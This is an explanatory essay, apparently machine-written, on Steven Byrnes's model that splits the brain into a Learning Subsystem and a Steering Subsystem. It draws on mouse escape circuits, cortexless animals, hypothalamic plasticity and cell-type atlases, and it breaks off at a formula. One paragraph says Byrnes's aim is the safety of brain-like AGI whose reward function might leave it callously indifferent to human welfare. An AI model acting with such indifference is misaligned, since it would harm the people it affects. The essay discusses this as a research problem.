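# The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem: A Two-Part Model of the Brain

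## The two-part division and the brain regions it sorts

The two-subsystem model divides the brain into parts that must learn before they are useful to the animal and parts that work from the start. Its fullest statement is a series of essays by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, initially produces signals no more useful than random ones, and improves only by learning during life. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits that the genome builds. The next essay, *Two subsystems*, names these parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes chose "steering" because the genome-built part sends rewards and corrections that shape what the other part learns to do.

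The two-part model makes the unusual claim that an animal's instincts and its learning depend on different brain regions. On this view, circuits in the brainstem make a mouse bolt from a dark shape growing overhead. The mouse's visual cortex could not have supplied this reflex, because at birth no cell there yet represented hawks.

### The regions

The percentages below for the cerebellum and thalamus come from *Topographic volume-standardization atlas of the human brain* (Akeret, van Niftrik and colleagues, 2021), a study of brain scans from 30 healthy adults. Their mean brain volume was 1,093 cubic centimetres, excluding the fluid-filled ventricles. The brainstem figure is calculated from the volumes in *BrainView*, a report on measuring software, which gives 25 millilitres for the brainstem, 517 for each hemisphere and 143 for the cerebellum. The other sizes are rough.

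| Region | Where it lies | Size | Usual account of its job | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer sheet of both hemispheres | About four fifths of the brain, with the white matter under it | Perception, planning, language, voluntary movement | Learning |
| Hippocampus | The curled inner edge of the cortex, deep in the temporal lobe | A few cubic centimetres a side | Memory for events and places | Learning |
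| Amygdala | Just in front of the hippocampus | One or two cubic centimetres a side | Fear and other emotional reactions | Learning |
| Striatum | Deep in each hemisphere | Between 1% and 2% | Choosing actions, forming habits, learning from reward | Learning |
| Pallidum | Against the inner side of the striatum | Well under 1% | Passing on the striatum's output | Partly Steering, partly unsettled |
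| Thalamus | The centre of the brain, above the brainstem | 1.3% | Relaying signals to the cortex and between its areas | Mixed |
| Cerebellum | Behind the brainstem, under the back of the hemispheres | 10.7% | Coordinating and timing movement | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | The base of the brain, below the thalamus | About an almond | Hunger, thirst, temperature, sex, hormones | Steering |
| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord | About 2% | Breathing, heartbeat, arousal, reflexes | Steering |

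Byrnes sorts brain regions more by their embryonic origin than by adult anatomy. In the embryo, the future hemispheres consist of three zones: the pallium, the striatal zone and the pallidum. The pallium becomes the cortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The striatal zone becomes another part of the amygdala and the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Byrnes assigns everything from these two zones to the Learning Subsystem. That includes the amygdala, which popular accounts often treat as the source of instinctive fear, and its placement there is one of the model's riskier claims. He expects some small exceptions, possibly including the olfactory bulb, which develops from the pallium but seems to work more like part of the thalamus.

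Byrnes has changed the sorting once. He first put the whole of the hemispheres, including the pallidum, on the learning side along with the thalamus, which brought that side to 96% of the brain. In July 2024 he took out the pallidum, because parts of it look like an extension of the brainstem's arousal system and the rest could belong on either side. He also took out the thalamus. One of its main roles is to form part of the cortex's learning machinery, but it does other things as well, and he did not want to overclaim. The learning share fell to "over 90%". Most of that drop is a margin for error, since the thalamus is 1.3% of the brain and Akeret and colleagues found that the pallidum makes up only 14% of the basal ganglia, the cluster it forms with the striatum.

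The 90% figure is consistent with measurements of brain mass. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists the cortex with its white matter at 81.8% of human brain mass, the cerebellum at 10.3% and everything else at 7.8%, so the cortex and cerebellum exceed 90% even without the striatum. But that total includes a lot of white matter, the long fibres that carry signals from place to place. Cortical grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the connections, is only 42% of brain mass.

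Counting neurons gives a more lopsided result. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cortex according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives 0.7 billion for everything outside the cortex and cerebellum, which is less than 1% of the total and still includes the striatum and thalamus. Size is a poor guide to importance, though. A small stroke in the brainstem can kill, while one of the same size in the cortex may leave a person unable to use a few words.

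### What "learning from scratch" means

A part of the brain learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its early outputs help survival or reproduction only by luck, and a learning algorithm that runs during life then makes them useful. Byrnes compares this to an artificial neural network, which starts with random connection strengths, called weights, and produces useless output until training adjusts them. He also compares it to a memory store such as the hippocampus, which starts out empty and becomes valuable later, since a newborn has almost nothing to recall. He proposes that the whole cortex, striatum and cerebellum are very elaborate memory stores.

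This differs from the old doctrine of the blank slate, though the two are easy to confuse. The genome may still supply the rules for changing connections, the rules for turning inputs into outputs, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. None of this has to be simple. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still satisfy his definition, though he doubts that the cortex is like that.

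A convolutional network, a standard type of program for recognising images, shows that a learning system can be heavily designed and still start out random. Engineers fix its architecture in advance. Each unit in the first layer receives input from only a small patch of the picture. The network applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image, so a detector for vertical edges works everywhere in it, and later layers combine the results over larger areas. These choices build in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape remains the same when it moves. But the weights begin as random numbers, so the untrained network cannot tell a cat from a bus. Training compares the network's guess for each picture with the correct label, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of pictures. The architecture speeds up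 this process and makes the network more likely to learn some patterns than others.

Orderly wiring in a newborn's cortex would refute the model only if that wiring were also useful to the newborn.

The model also does not imply that nurture matters more than nature, because the hypothalamus and brainstem can hold any number of instincts, and a learning algorithm can serve an innate end. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird babbles, the brainstem scores each attempt, and the bird learns to sing by trial and error. Every member of the species might end up with much the same song, which a naturalist would rightly call innate even though the circuits that produce it learned it from scratch.

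"Plasticity" is a more confusing term, because it covers any lasting change in the brain, and the Steering Subsystem has plenty of those. Byrnes's examples include a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins, and one in the rat that increases the appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. He regards such circuits as something like counters and calls them "idiosyncratic mutable variables". A counter may have a single adjustable quantity, while a learning algorithm has thousands or millions, and enlarging the counter would not make it work better. Byrnes accepts that some cases could in principle fall in between, but says every real case he has come across is clearly one or the other. The distinction seems fair, but it also lets a defender of the model dismiss any evidence that experience changes the brainstem by calling the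 change a counter. That reply is convincing only if someone has shown that few quantities change.

Learning starts before birth, so Byrnes's frequent phrase "useless at birth" is an oversimplification, as he admits. A fetus hears sounds, moves its limbs and senses the state of its own body. Its retinas also produce waves of firing before there is anything to see, which might serve as practice data for a learning algorithm. There is no single moment when a growing brain stops being built and starts learning, so the definition has to rest on how a circuit became useful rather than when.

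### Three kinds of learning

Learning algorithms differ in the feedback they get. In supervised learning, a teaching signal specifies what the output should have been, as the label does for the picture of the cat. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a score for how well things went, and the learner must find out by trial which of its actions led to that score. In self-supervised or predictive learning, the system predicts a missing or future part of its own input and corrects itself when that part arrives, so it needs no separate teacher.

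Prediction alone might be enough for the cortex to build a detailed picture of the world, but that picture would contain no reason to prefer being fed to being hungry. The Learning Subsystem depends for such preferences on evaluation signals, which are rewards and corrections from the Steering Subsystem. In a deliberately crude example from Byrnes, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may run similar algorithms, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person learns to win social standing because their brainstems reward different things. Similarly, one computer program can master either chess or Go, depending on the game it plays and the reward it receives.

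### Where the model came from

Part of the idea is older than Byrnes's series. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) argued that the brain improves itself by optimising cost functions, numerical measures of how badly a circuit is doing. They proposed that these measures differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows up, and that learning happens inside structures already suited to the problem. Their case for evolved cost functions is that the world offers few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and nothing ensures that a generic algorithm trained on the unlabelled ones will learn what the animal needs, in the order it needs it. Evolution could fix this with crude starting rules. A circuit might first pick out faces by looking for two dots above a line, then use those faces to learn to read expressions. A duckling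 stores a template of its parent and then uses it to guide how it learns other skills, such as foraging.

That paper allowed one brain area to generate the cost function for another, and the circuits that compute the costs to be shaped by both genes and learning, so it did not assign the teacher's role to a single part of the brain. The sharper anatomical split traces back instead to Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer and brain theorist who contrasts an "old brain" with a "new brain" that learns. Byrnes says Hawkins's books helped push him towards his own view, but he rejects the labels as baggage from Paul MacLean's discredited theory of the triune brain.

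Byrnes wrote his series, first published in early 2022, to explore how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence built on the same principles as the brain. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), the programmers of such a system would have to write its reward function, the counterpart of the innate drives, and nobody yet knows how to write one that would keep the system from being callously indifferent to human welfare. This purpose affects which neuroscience he covers. He writes a lot about where evaluation signals come from and comparatively little about how the cortex learns, partly because he would prefer that nobody work out the latter until safety research is further along. His January 2026 revision kept the main claims but reworked the passage on plasticity and extended the survey of who agrees with him.

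Byrnes finds it surprisingly hard to tell how widely his view is accepted. He expects support from modellers in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, who explain thought by learning in networks of simple units. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains specialised innate modules. Another rival view is that the cortex is a learning machine but evolution has "pretrained" it, so that it starts with useful weights which experience then refines. This view is harder to distinguish from Byrnes's by experiment, because both imply that adult skills depend heavily on learning.

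Some researchers have recently taken up the model. Adam Marblestone, first author on the 2016 paper, wrote an admiring account of it for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, but he called it far from validated in its details and thought a proper test would need very large brain-mapping projects. In an interview, Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he described it as "very speculative". Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopted both of Byrnes's names, put the pallidum firmly on the steering side, and used the division to explain why the hypothalamus and brainstem contain so many more kinds of neuron than the cortex. Their paper is a sign that the idea has reached cell biology, but they did not arrive at it independently, since they thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and for help during the writing.

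### What the model predicts

A theory that makes room for innate architecture, learning in the womb and counters in the brainstem might end up making room for anything. This one does rule some things out:

1. Any behaviour that is useful without learning, at whatever age it appears, should originate in the Steering Subsystem. An unlearned and useful behaviour that the cortex, striatum, amygdala or cerebellum orchestrates would count directly against the model.
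2. Everything useful that the learning regions do should have a source they could have learned it from, whether an evaluation signal or the regularities in their own input. A skill with no possible teacher would be a serious problem.
3. Each sense should feed both subsystems. The genome cannot attach a reflex to the cortical neurons that stand for "hawk", since it has no way of knowing which neurons those will be. The brainstem needs a detector of its own, and for vision it has one in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain.
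4. Order that exists in the learning regions before experience should be the sort of thing an engineer gives an untrained network, or else a result of learning from spontaneous activity. Ready-made content that already guides behaviour would contradict the model.
5. The genome's most detailed, single-purpose designs should cluster in the Steering Subsystem, which is where Chen and Macosko's argument about cell types comes in.
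6. Every want should trace back, by however long a route, to an innate drive.

Evidence that the cortex is similar throughout bears on the model less directly. Byrnes argues that if the whole cortex runs one algorithm, learning from scratch more or less follows, since he sees no other way for the same machinery to handle vision in one place and language in another. But learning from scratch doesn't require a uniform cortex, as his example of 50,000 algorithms shows. Finding that a patch of cortex took on a new job after its input changed would therefore support the model, while finding that it failed to do so would count more against a uniform cortex than against learning from scratch.

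Another argument concerns fine wiring. The human cerebellum contains some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each cell's exact connections, and suspects that at the smallest scale the cells connect at random. Comparable cells are wired differently in genetically identical fruit flies, though he is unsure whether the same is true of vertebrates. If the mixing is random, downstream circuits can use it only by learning to. An experiment that found a detailed genetic plan for those connections would remove one of his main reasons for confidence.

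The first prediction is hard to test, even in newborns. Byrnes would first ask whether the reported behaviour is real. Researchers have argued for decades over the claim, repeated in popular books, that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. It then takes careful work to show which part of the brain produces the behaviour, and more to show that the infant had not already learned it. By three months, a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and even on its first day it has already spent months in the womb.

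## What the hypothalamus and brainstem do without learning

Several senses send signals to two separate places in the brain. Visual signals go to the superior colliculus in the midbrain and, through the thalamus, to the visual cortex. Taste signals go to a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and to a patch of cortex. Byrnes says he would deliberately put two sets of sensory processors into a brain-like machine. He disagrees with the neuroscientist David Linden, who treats the duplication as a clumsy result of evolution, which cannot plan ahead.

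His reason is that a fixed reaction needs a fixed trigger, and the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent a hawk. Genes can guide connections only between cells that already differ in some way, such as type, position or chemical markers. A detector built from such cells has to be crude. It can respond to a dark patch that grows quickly in the upper part of the view, but it cannot tell a hawk from a disk on a screen, so experimenters can find out which features matter by changing the disk.

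### From a dark disk to a run for shelter

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice one at a time into a box with a monitor overhead and a small nest in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disk appeared directly above the animal. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the visual field in a quarter of a second, roughly from the width of a thumb at arm's length to that of a spread hand. This was repeated 15 times. Most of the mice ran for the nest, and the others froze. Three of the ten set off before the disk had finished growing.

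The escape response depended on the disk's color, growth, position and speed. No mouse fled within a second from a white disk that grew, a white disk that shrank, or a disk that darkened without growing. A growing black disk under the floor caused no escapes. Mice fled within a second when the disk expanded at 35 degrees a second, but not at a tenth of that speed.

The mice reacted the first time they saw the disk, which suggests that they had not learned to fear it. But they were 8 to 12 weeks old and had presumably seen many hands reach down into their cages, which weakens this evidence.

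The pathway from the eye to the legs is short. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina control defensive responses* identifies a retinal cell, the VG3 amacrine cell, that responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of movement. It passes its signal to two types of ganglion cell, whose fibres run to the superior colliculus. Neurons near the surface of the colliculus respond to many kinds of image, each neuron covering a small part of the field of view. According to the review *The Superior Colliculus*, deeper neurons respond selectively to looming, wherever in the field of view it appears.

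The deep colliculus connects to the periaqueductal grey, a column of tissue around the fluid-filled channel in the midbrain. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *How does your brain decide what to do in a threatening situation?* (2018) describes how Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and their colleagues traced a mouse's decision to flee to this connection. Activity in the colliculus rises with threat, but the connection is weak and fails most of the time. Only a strong and sustained signal gets across, and the mouse runs once enough neurons in the periaqueductal grey are firing. The team's evidence for where the threshold lies comes from both recordings and switching off this one connection.

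Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, later studied inhibitory neurons that hold back the neurons that start the run. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* reports that these inhibitory neurons fire continually, even without any input. Activating them with light as the threat appeared cut the chance of escape from 88% to 13%. Silencing them during a low-contrast threat raised it from 28% to 78%. These neurons also help to end the run, since mice stopped short of the shelter when the researchers activated them midway and overshot it when the researchers silenced them.

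A comparison of two deer mouse species, one living in dense vegetation and the other in open fields, gives better evidence that heredity sets the threshold. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, showed laboratory-born adults of both species the same looming disk. At medium contrast, 24 of 25 vegetation mice ran, but only 6 of 28 field mice did. At full contrast, most animals of both species ran, though the field mice often froze first. Neurons in the upper colliculus were equally sensitive to contrast in the two species, so the field mice were not simply worse at seeing the disk.

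The difference showed up in the periaqueductal grey. Stimulating it made the vegetation mice, but not the field mice, speed up, and suppressing it made the vegetation mice escape as late as the field mice. The mice were born in a laboratory, so they could not have learned which habit suited their ancestors' habitat. Evolution seems to have changed a threshold in the brainstem and left the detector mostly unchanged.

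This circuit works without the cortex, although the cortex can adjust it. *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses* (Zhao, Liu and Cang, 2014) found that the visual cortex changes how strongly the colliculus responds to looming, but not which images it responds to. In *Life without cortex*, Turan (2021) deleted a gene in the embryonic cells that produce the neocortex and hippocampus, so the mice she tested had never grown either. All but one of these mice fled from the disk, and they reacted as quickly as normal mice.

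However, the mutants often failed to reach the shelter. Normal mice ran inside and stayed there, while the mutants made one dash after another as the disk repeated. Mice whose upper cortex and hippocampus had been surgically removed behaved much the same way. The surgical group matters because a brain that grows without a cortex might wire its brainstem differently to compensate.

Both groups still had a striatum and a cerebellum, which Byrnes also assigns to the Learning Subsystem. The circuit also branches into other parts of that subsystem. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes*, a study of mice with a developmental disorder, summarises evidence that routes from the colliculus through the midbrain to the amygdala and nucleus accumbens can modify escape. Freezing follows a partly separate route. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018),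 in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, found two groups of neurons in the colliculus with diverging pathways. Byrnes's description of the reaction as running entirely within the brainstem is right for the shortest route. However, none of these experiments tested whether a mouse would still run after the entire Learning Subsystem was removed.

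### Newborns and animals without a cortex

Newborns are a better test than adult mice of what works before learning. Suckling is the obvious behaviour to look at, since a newborn mammal that cannot suckle dies. Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw (1982) reported that infant rats appeared to suckle normally after their cortex was surgically removed. This is good evidence that the cortex does not control suckling, but the striatum or amygdala might still contribute, because the operation spared the tissue beneath the cortex.

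Leopold and Averbeck (2021), in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, note that suckling depends on circuits in the hypothalamus and on olfactory structures that respond to the mother's pheromones. Smell enters the brain through the olfactory bulb, which is part of the forebrain, so at least some of the fixed detector for these pheromones may lie outside the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes already allows the bulb as a possible exception, but a few more exceptions along the path from nose to hypothalamus would make the boundary between his two subsystems less clear.

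The calls of infant mice fit the model less well. Turan cites a study of a similar cortexless mutant whose ultrasonic calls seemed normal. But in *Mouse pups lacking a cerebral cortex develop abnormal vocal behavior*, Boyd, Vargas and Jarvis reanalysed calls from adult mutants and found that a machine classifier could tell them from those of normal mice. They also report abnormal calling in pups. This doesn't necessarily mean that the cortex produces the calls. Turan mentions that cortexless mice have a low birth weight, and a small, unhealthy pup might well sound different. Still, the finding weakens any claim that losing the cortex makes no difference to a newborn.

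In humans the nearest equivalent is hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which a fetus loses most of both cerebral hemispheres, usually because their blood supply fails. Fluid fills the space, but the brainstem survives. Affected babies may suck, swallow, cry and move so normally in their first weeks that doctors miss the condition. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes how some of these children behave later, based partly on a week Bjorn Merker spent with five families. The children were awake and responsive, smiled and laughed, fussed when upset, and preferred certain people, toys and tunes.

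For the two-part model, the first weeks are more informative than the later years. A child who prefers a familiar person has learned something, and could have learned it with the cerebellum or with surviving bits of cortex, which vary from case to case. Parents and sympathetic visitors may also overinterpret a smile. But the condition shows that a human newborn can do what newborns ordinarily do with very little cortex. Merker's thesis that the brainstem can support consciousness is a separate claim and much harder to establish.

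Healthy infants provide a different kind of evidence. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, whom Byrnes cites in support, argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. In their view, developmental psychologists have often credited the infant cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

However, the cortex could contain innate knowledge before it can control the muscles, so someone who thinks evolution has "pretrained" the cortex could still accept everything Blumberg and Adolph say about movement. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at activity inside the young cortex, including with infant brain scans. The argument about movement also has little bearing on the amygdala or striatum.

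### Crude cues that start learning

A fixed detector that makes an infant look at the right thing can supply a learning circuit with good examples. Faces are the best-known case. Johnson, Dziurawiec, Ellis and Morton (1991) moved simple drawings slowly past babies in the first hour after birth. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face-like pattern than to follow a scrambled face or a blank shape. This preference faded during the second month.

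In the same year, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed two mechanisms. One, probably below the cortex, needs no experience of faces and turns the infant towards anything with roughly the right arrangement of features. The other, in the cortex, learns what faces look like from the resulting views. On this account, the early tracking fades as the cortex takes over control of gaze. The first mechanism does not have to recognise a mother or read an expression, and a very rough template is enough when the only face-like objects in the room are people.

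The evidence that the tracking is unlearned is strong, since there are no faces to see in the womb, but the evidence that it is subcortical is weaker. Leopold and Averbeck point to neurons in the superior colliculus of macaque monkeys that respond very quickly to face-like patterns, but the monkeys were adults with years of experience. Their review offers firmer evidence for the learning half of the proposal. Genes seem to determine where the face-selective patches are in the primate cortex, but they work normally only after the animal has had experience of faces.

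Experiments on chicks separated the two mechanisms more clearly. A newly hatched chick will imprint on a conspicuous moving object, learning its appearance and following it. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Johnson and others trained chicks on artificial objects such as a rotating red box. The chicks came to prefer the familiar box, but they also tended to approach a stuffed hen, even if they had never seen one.

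The researchers then destroyed a small region of the forebrain, which they called the IMHV. The chicks lost their learned preference for the box but still tended to approach the hen. They also had trouble learning to tell one hen from another. Their attraction to the hen depended mainly on its head and neck, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as well.

The IMHV belongs to the bird's pallium, the same embryonic region that produces the mammalian cortex, so the location of the learned part fits the model. The experiments tell us less about where the built-in preference comes from, because Horn's group removed only a small piece of the pallium and the preference could depend on another piece.

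Leopold and Averbeck extend the idea from looking to behaviour in general. They call the hypothalamus the tutor and the telencephalon (the cerebral hemispheres) the student. The hypothalamus makes a young animal hungry, playful or curious, and the forebrain learns from what happens when the animal acts on these states. For instance, a pup that suckles for milk also spends hours close to its mother and siblings, and learns their smells, which it later uses to recognise them.

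In its simplest form, this kind of teaching needs no wiring between the hypothalamus and the forebrain, because the behaviour alone brings in the right experiences. In practice, the hypothalamus connects to the forebrain both directly and through the thalamus and the dopamine system, which can signal that an action has met a need. This account is close to Byrnes's, and it was not written to defend his division of the brain. But it comes from a perspective article that reports no new experiment. The theory also depends on when particular hypothalamic circuits start to drive behaviour, which the authors admit is not known precisely.

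### Whether the hypothalamus learns too

Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) let male mice win a series of fights over several days, which made most of them more aggressive. In these mice, connections strengthened onto a group of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region that controls both attack and mating. Artificially strengthening those connections increased the effect of winning, and weakening them reduced it. About a quarter of the mice did not become more aggressive. They had less testosterone, and their connections did not strengthen. When they were given extra testosterone, winning strengthened the connections and made them more aggressive.

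Byrnes replies that this is only a counter, and the reply is convincing in this case. Only the strength of one pathway changes, it changes in one direction, and a hormone determines whether it changes at all. The pathway also starts in an area on the border of the amygdala and hippocampus, so one end of it is in the Learning Subsystem.

Byrnes's reply is weaker for the superior colliculus, which has to keep its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned. The maps shift if an animal wears prism glasses. He guesses that this might take only eight adjustable numbers, for the scale and position of each map, but says he does not know the details. If every part of a map can shift separately, the number would be far higher. Even then, the colliculus would only be learning to align maps that already exist.

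The hardest case comes from Remedios and colleagues (2017), who watched individual neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus through miniature microscopes. In sexually and socially inexperienced male mice, male and female visitors activated overlapping sets of neurons. As the mice gained experience, the two sets separated. The sets stayed mixed in mice that could sniff visitors but could not mount or attack them. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female separated the sets and led the mice to attack males a day later.

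Many neurons changed what they responded to, and the result was a distinction between two kinds of animal. A single counter does not describe this change, which looks a lot like what a learning algorithm produces. The model could still be right if the hypothalamus was passing on a distinction that the amygdala had learned, or if the experience set off a change already specified by the genome, as a single hormone surge can start puberty. The second explanation seems plausible because so little experience was needed, and because contact with a female changed how the mouse treated males.

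Ann Kennedy, a theorist who studies these circuits, takes a middle position. In Middlebrooks's interview *Ann Kennedy explains the theoretical neuroscience of survival behaviors* (2025), she said that subcortical structures certainly learn, and that experience and activity help to wire them up. But they tend to converge on the same drives and behaviours in every animal, even though the wiring differs cell by cell. If she is right, Byrnes's claim that the hypothalamus contains only a few adjustable settings is too strong, but his broader claim, that it does not learn in an open-ended way, could still be true. Pairing mating or fighting with a smell that has no natural meaning would test the broader claim directly. If hypothalamic neurons learned to distinguish visiting animals by that smell without help from the amygdala, that claim would be doubtful too.

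Mice without a cortex can still learn to solve mazes. Kennedy said that they do not learn especially well, but Zheng (2026), in *Cognition with and without cortex*, found that they struggle mostly at the start. They took about three times as long as normal mice to discover the reward in a maze. After that they learned a short route to it in one go, remembered it for months, and solved new mazes faster because they had solved the first. This is open-ended learning, and these mice had no hippocampus and were missing most of the neocortex. It counts against the model only if the brainstem or hypothalamus did the learning, and the striatum and cerebellum are more likely candidates. The model predicts that a mouse that also lost those two regions would no longer learn mazes but would still run from the disk.

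## Cell types and repeated circuits in the cortex

Slices from the areas of the human cortex that handle sight, speech and finger movement look much alike under a microscope. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, a narrow column of neurons running through its layers, and that an area becomes visual or motor because of its connections. Byrnes uses a version of this idea, called cortical uniformity, as one of his arguments that the cortex learns from scratch.

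### The case for a common algorithm

The argument runs as follows:

1. Adult cortical areas do very different jobs.
2. They do them with similar circuits. The layers, the kinds of neuron and the connections between layers are much the same.
3. Similar circuits probably run similar algorithms.
4. If that algorithm came with its content already fixed, every area would do the same job.
5. A learning algorithm avoids this problem, because it can acquire different skills from different inputs and training signals.

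Artificial networks make the last step believable. The transformer, the design used in today's language models, can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on its training data.

Similar circuits are weaker evidence that the algorithm starts without built-in content. Two memory chips can look identical even though one is blank and the other was programmed at the factory. Evolution might likewise have given every cortical area the same architecture but different starting weights, as the "pretrained" view holds.

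Byrnes could reply that it would be hard for the genome to set those weights, just as it would be hard for it to specify the cortical neurons for "hawk". The number of cell types matters to the two-part model because, if two cortical areas contain the same few types of neuron, the genome has few labels it can use to wire a face detector into one and a grammar into the other.

The cortex varies a lot despite its uniformity. Its oldest parts have as few as three layers, most of the human cortex has six, and the visual cortex of primates has more. Jorstad, Close and colleagues describe how the layers of the human neocortex vary in size and in their mix of cells. The review *Spatial transcriptomics in neuroscience* gives a more extreme case from the mouse, in which one type of excitatory neuron (a neuron that makes others more likely to fire) makes up a third of all excitatory neurons in the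 visual cortex but is missing from the medial prefrontal cortex. Areas also differ in their long-range wiring, and perhaps in the evaluation signals that train them.

Byrnes compares these differences to the settings that engineers adjust in a network, such as the number of units in a layer. He considers the cortex uniform if a researcher who fully understood one patch would be well on the way to understanding any other. He points out that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. An engineer can similarly shrink one part of a network bit by bit until it disappears, and the network can still learn at every stage, whereas two unrelated programs have no useful halfway versions. The gradation therefore suggests that the two kinds of cortex are variants of one design, but it is weaker evidence about whether that design starts out empty.

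### Counting cell types

Neuroscientists used to sort neurons by shape, connections and electrical behaviour, which was slow and left many boundaries unclear. Single-cell sequencing lets them sort neurons by the genes the cells use. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but each kind makes RNA copies of a different selection. Researchers break a piece of brain into single cells or nuclei and trap each one in a droplet, where a chemical barcode attaches to its RNA. A machine reads all the RNA together, and software uses the barcodes to work out which genes each cell was using, then groups similar cells into clusters. Other methods detect RNA in thin slices of brain and show where each cluster's cells are.

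Two teams published atlases of the whole adult mouse brain in December 2023. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.4 million nuclei from 92 places in the brain. They kept splitting clusters as long as at least three marker genes separated the pieces, and ended with 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) kept about 4 million cells and found 5,322 clusters, which they grouped into 338 subclasses.

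The table gives neuron counts from Yao and colleagues. They grouped the neurons mainly by gene activity, so the groups do not follow the borders of brain regions exactly, and some clusters appear in two rows.

| Group of neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of those areas, the striatum and the pallidum | 52 | 1,051 |
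| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and the neighbouring habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the brainstem | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the brainstem and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The cerebellum has no separate row. Its inhibitory neurons share a row with those of the brainstem, and the atlas groups its granule cells with immature neurons and non-neuronal cells. But Yao and colleagues count the cerebellum, like the thalamus and the pallium, among the regions with few types. The pallium has 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major brain structures, and the team profiled far more cells from it, yet it had only an intermediate number of clusters.

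Langlieb and colleagues measured diversity differently, by counting how many cell types were needed to account for 95% of the cell signals they could place in each small structure. The midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. One of the most diverse structures was the periaqueductal grey, which sets a mouse's threshold for running from a looming disk.

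The human data are sparser. According to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, researchers sampled more than 3 million nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three dead donors. They found 461 clusters, divided these into 3,313 subclusters, and again saw high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain.

### A scaling law for cell types

These results surprised many neuroscientists. The retina contains dozens of types of neuron, many with a specific job, and researchers expected the cortex to have at least as many. The retina specialist Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might have 1,000 types. Chen and Macosko, who also led the work on the Langlieb atlas, set out to explain why deep structures had the greatest variety despite having far fewer neurons than the cortex.

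Their explanation is that learning regions and steering regions grow in different ways. A learning region stores what the animal has learned about the world, and it can store more with more copies of the same unit, such as a cortical column or one of the spiny neurons that fill the striatum. Engineers often improve artificial networks the same way, by adding weights without changing the design. The cells don't need special features for recognising faces or following music, because that content comes from the input. Chen and Macosko treat the modest differences between cortical areas as adjustments of the learning algorithm to particular kinds of input.

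A steering region needs variety because each reflex or drive solves a different problem. To make an animal swallow, a circuit in the medulla has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate with breathing to keep food out of the airway. Extra copies of that circuit would protect against injury, but they would not help with shivering or thirst. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax rules and other special cases one at a time. On their account, evolution adds abilities to these regions by adding new cell types.

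They support the link between cell types and drives with rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of neurons produced thirst, itch, nausea or a feeling of suffocation. They also argue that their account explains how the human cortex could expand so quickly. An embryo could make a larger cortex by producing more of the same cells, without much new information in the genome.

Chen and Macosko express the contrast as a pair of power laws. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T the number of types, a power law has the form

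T = c × N^a

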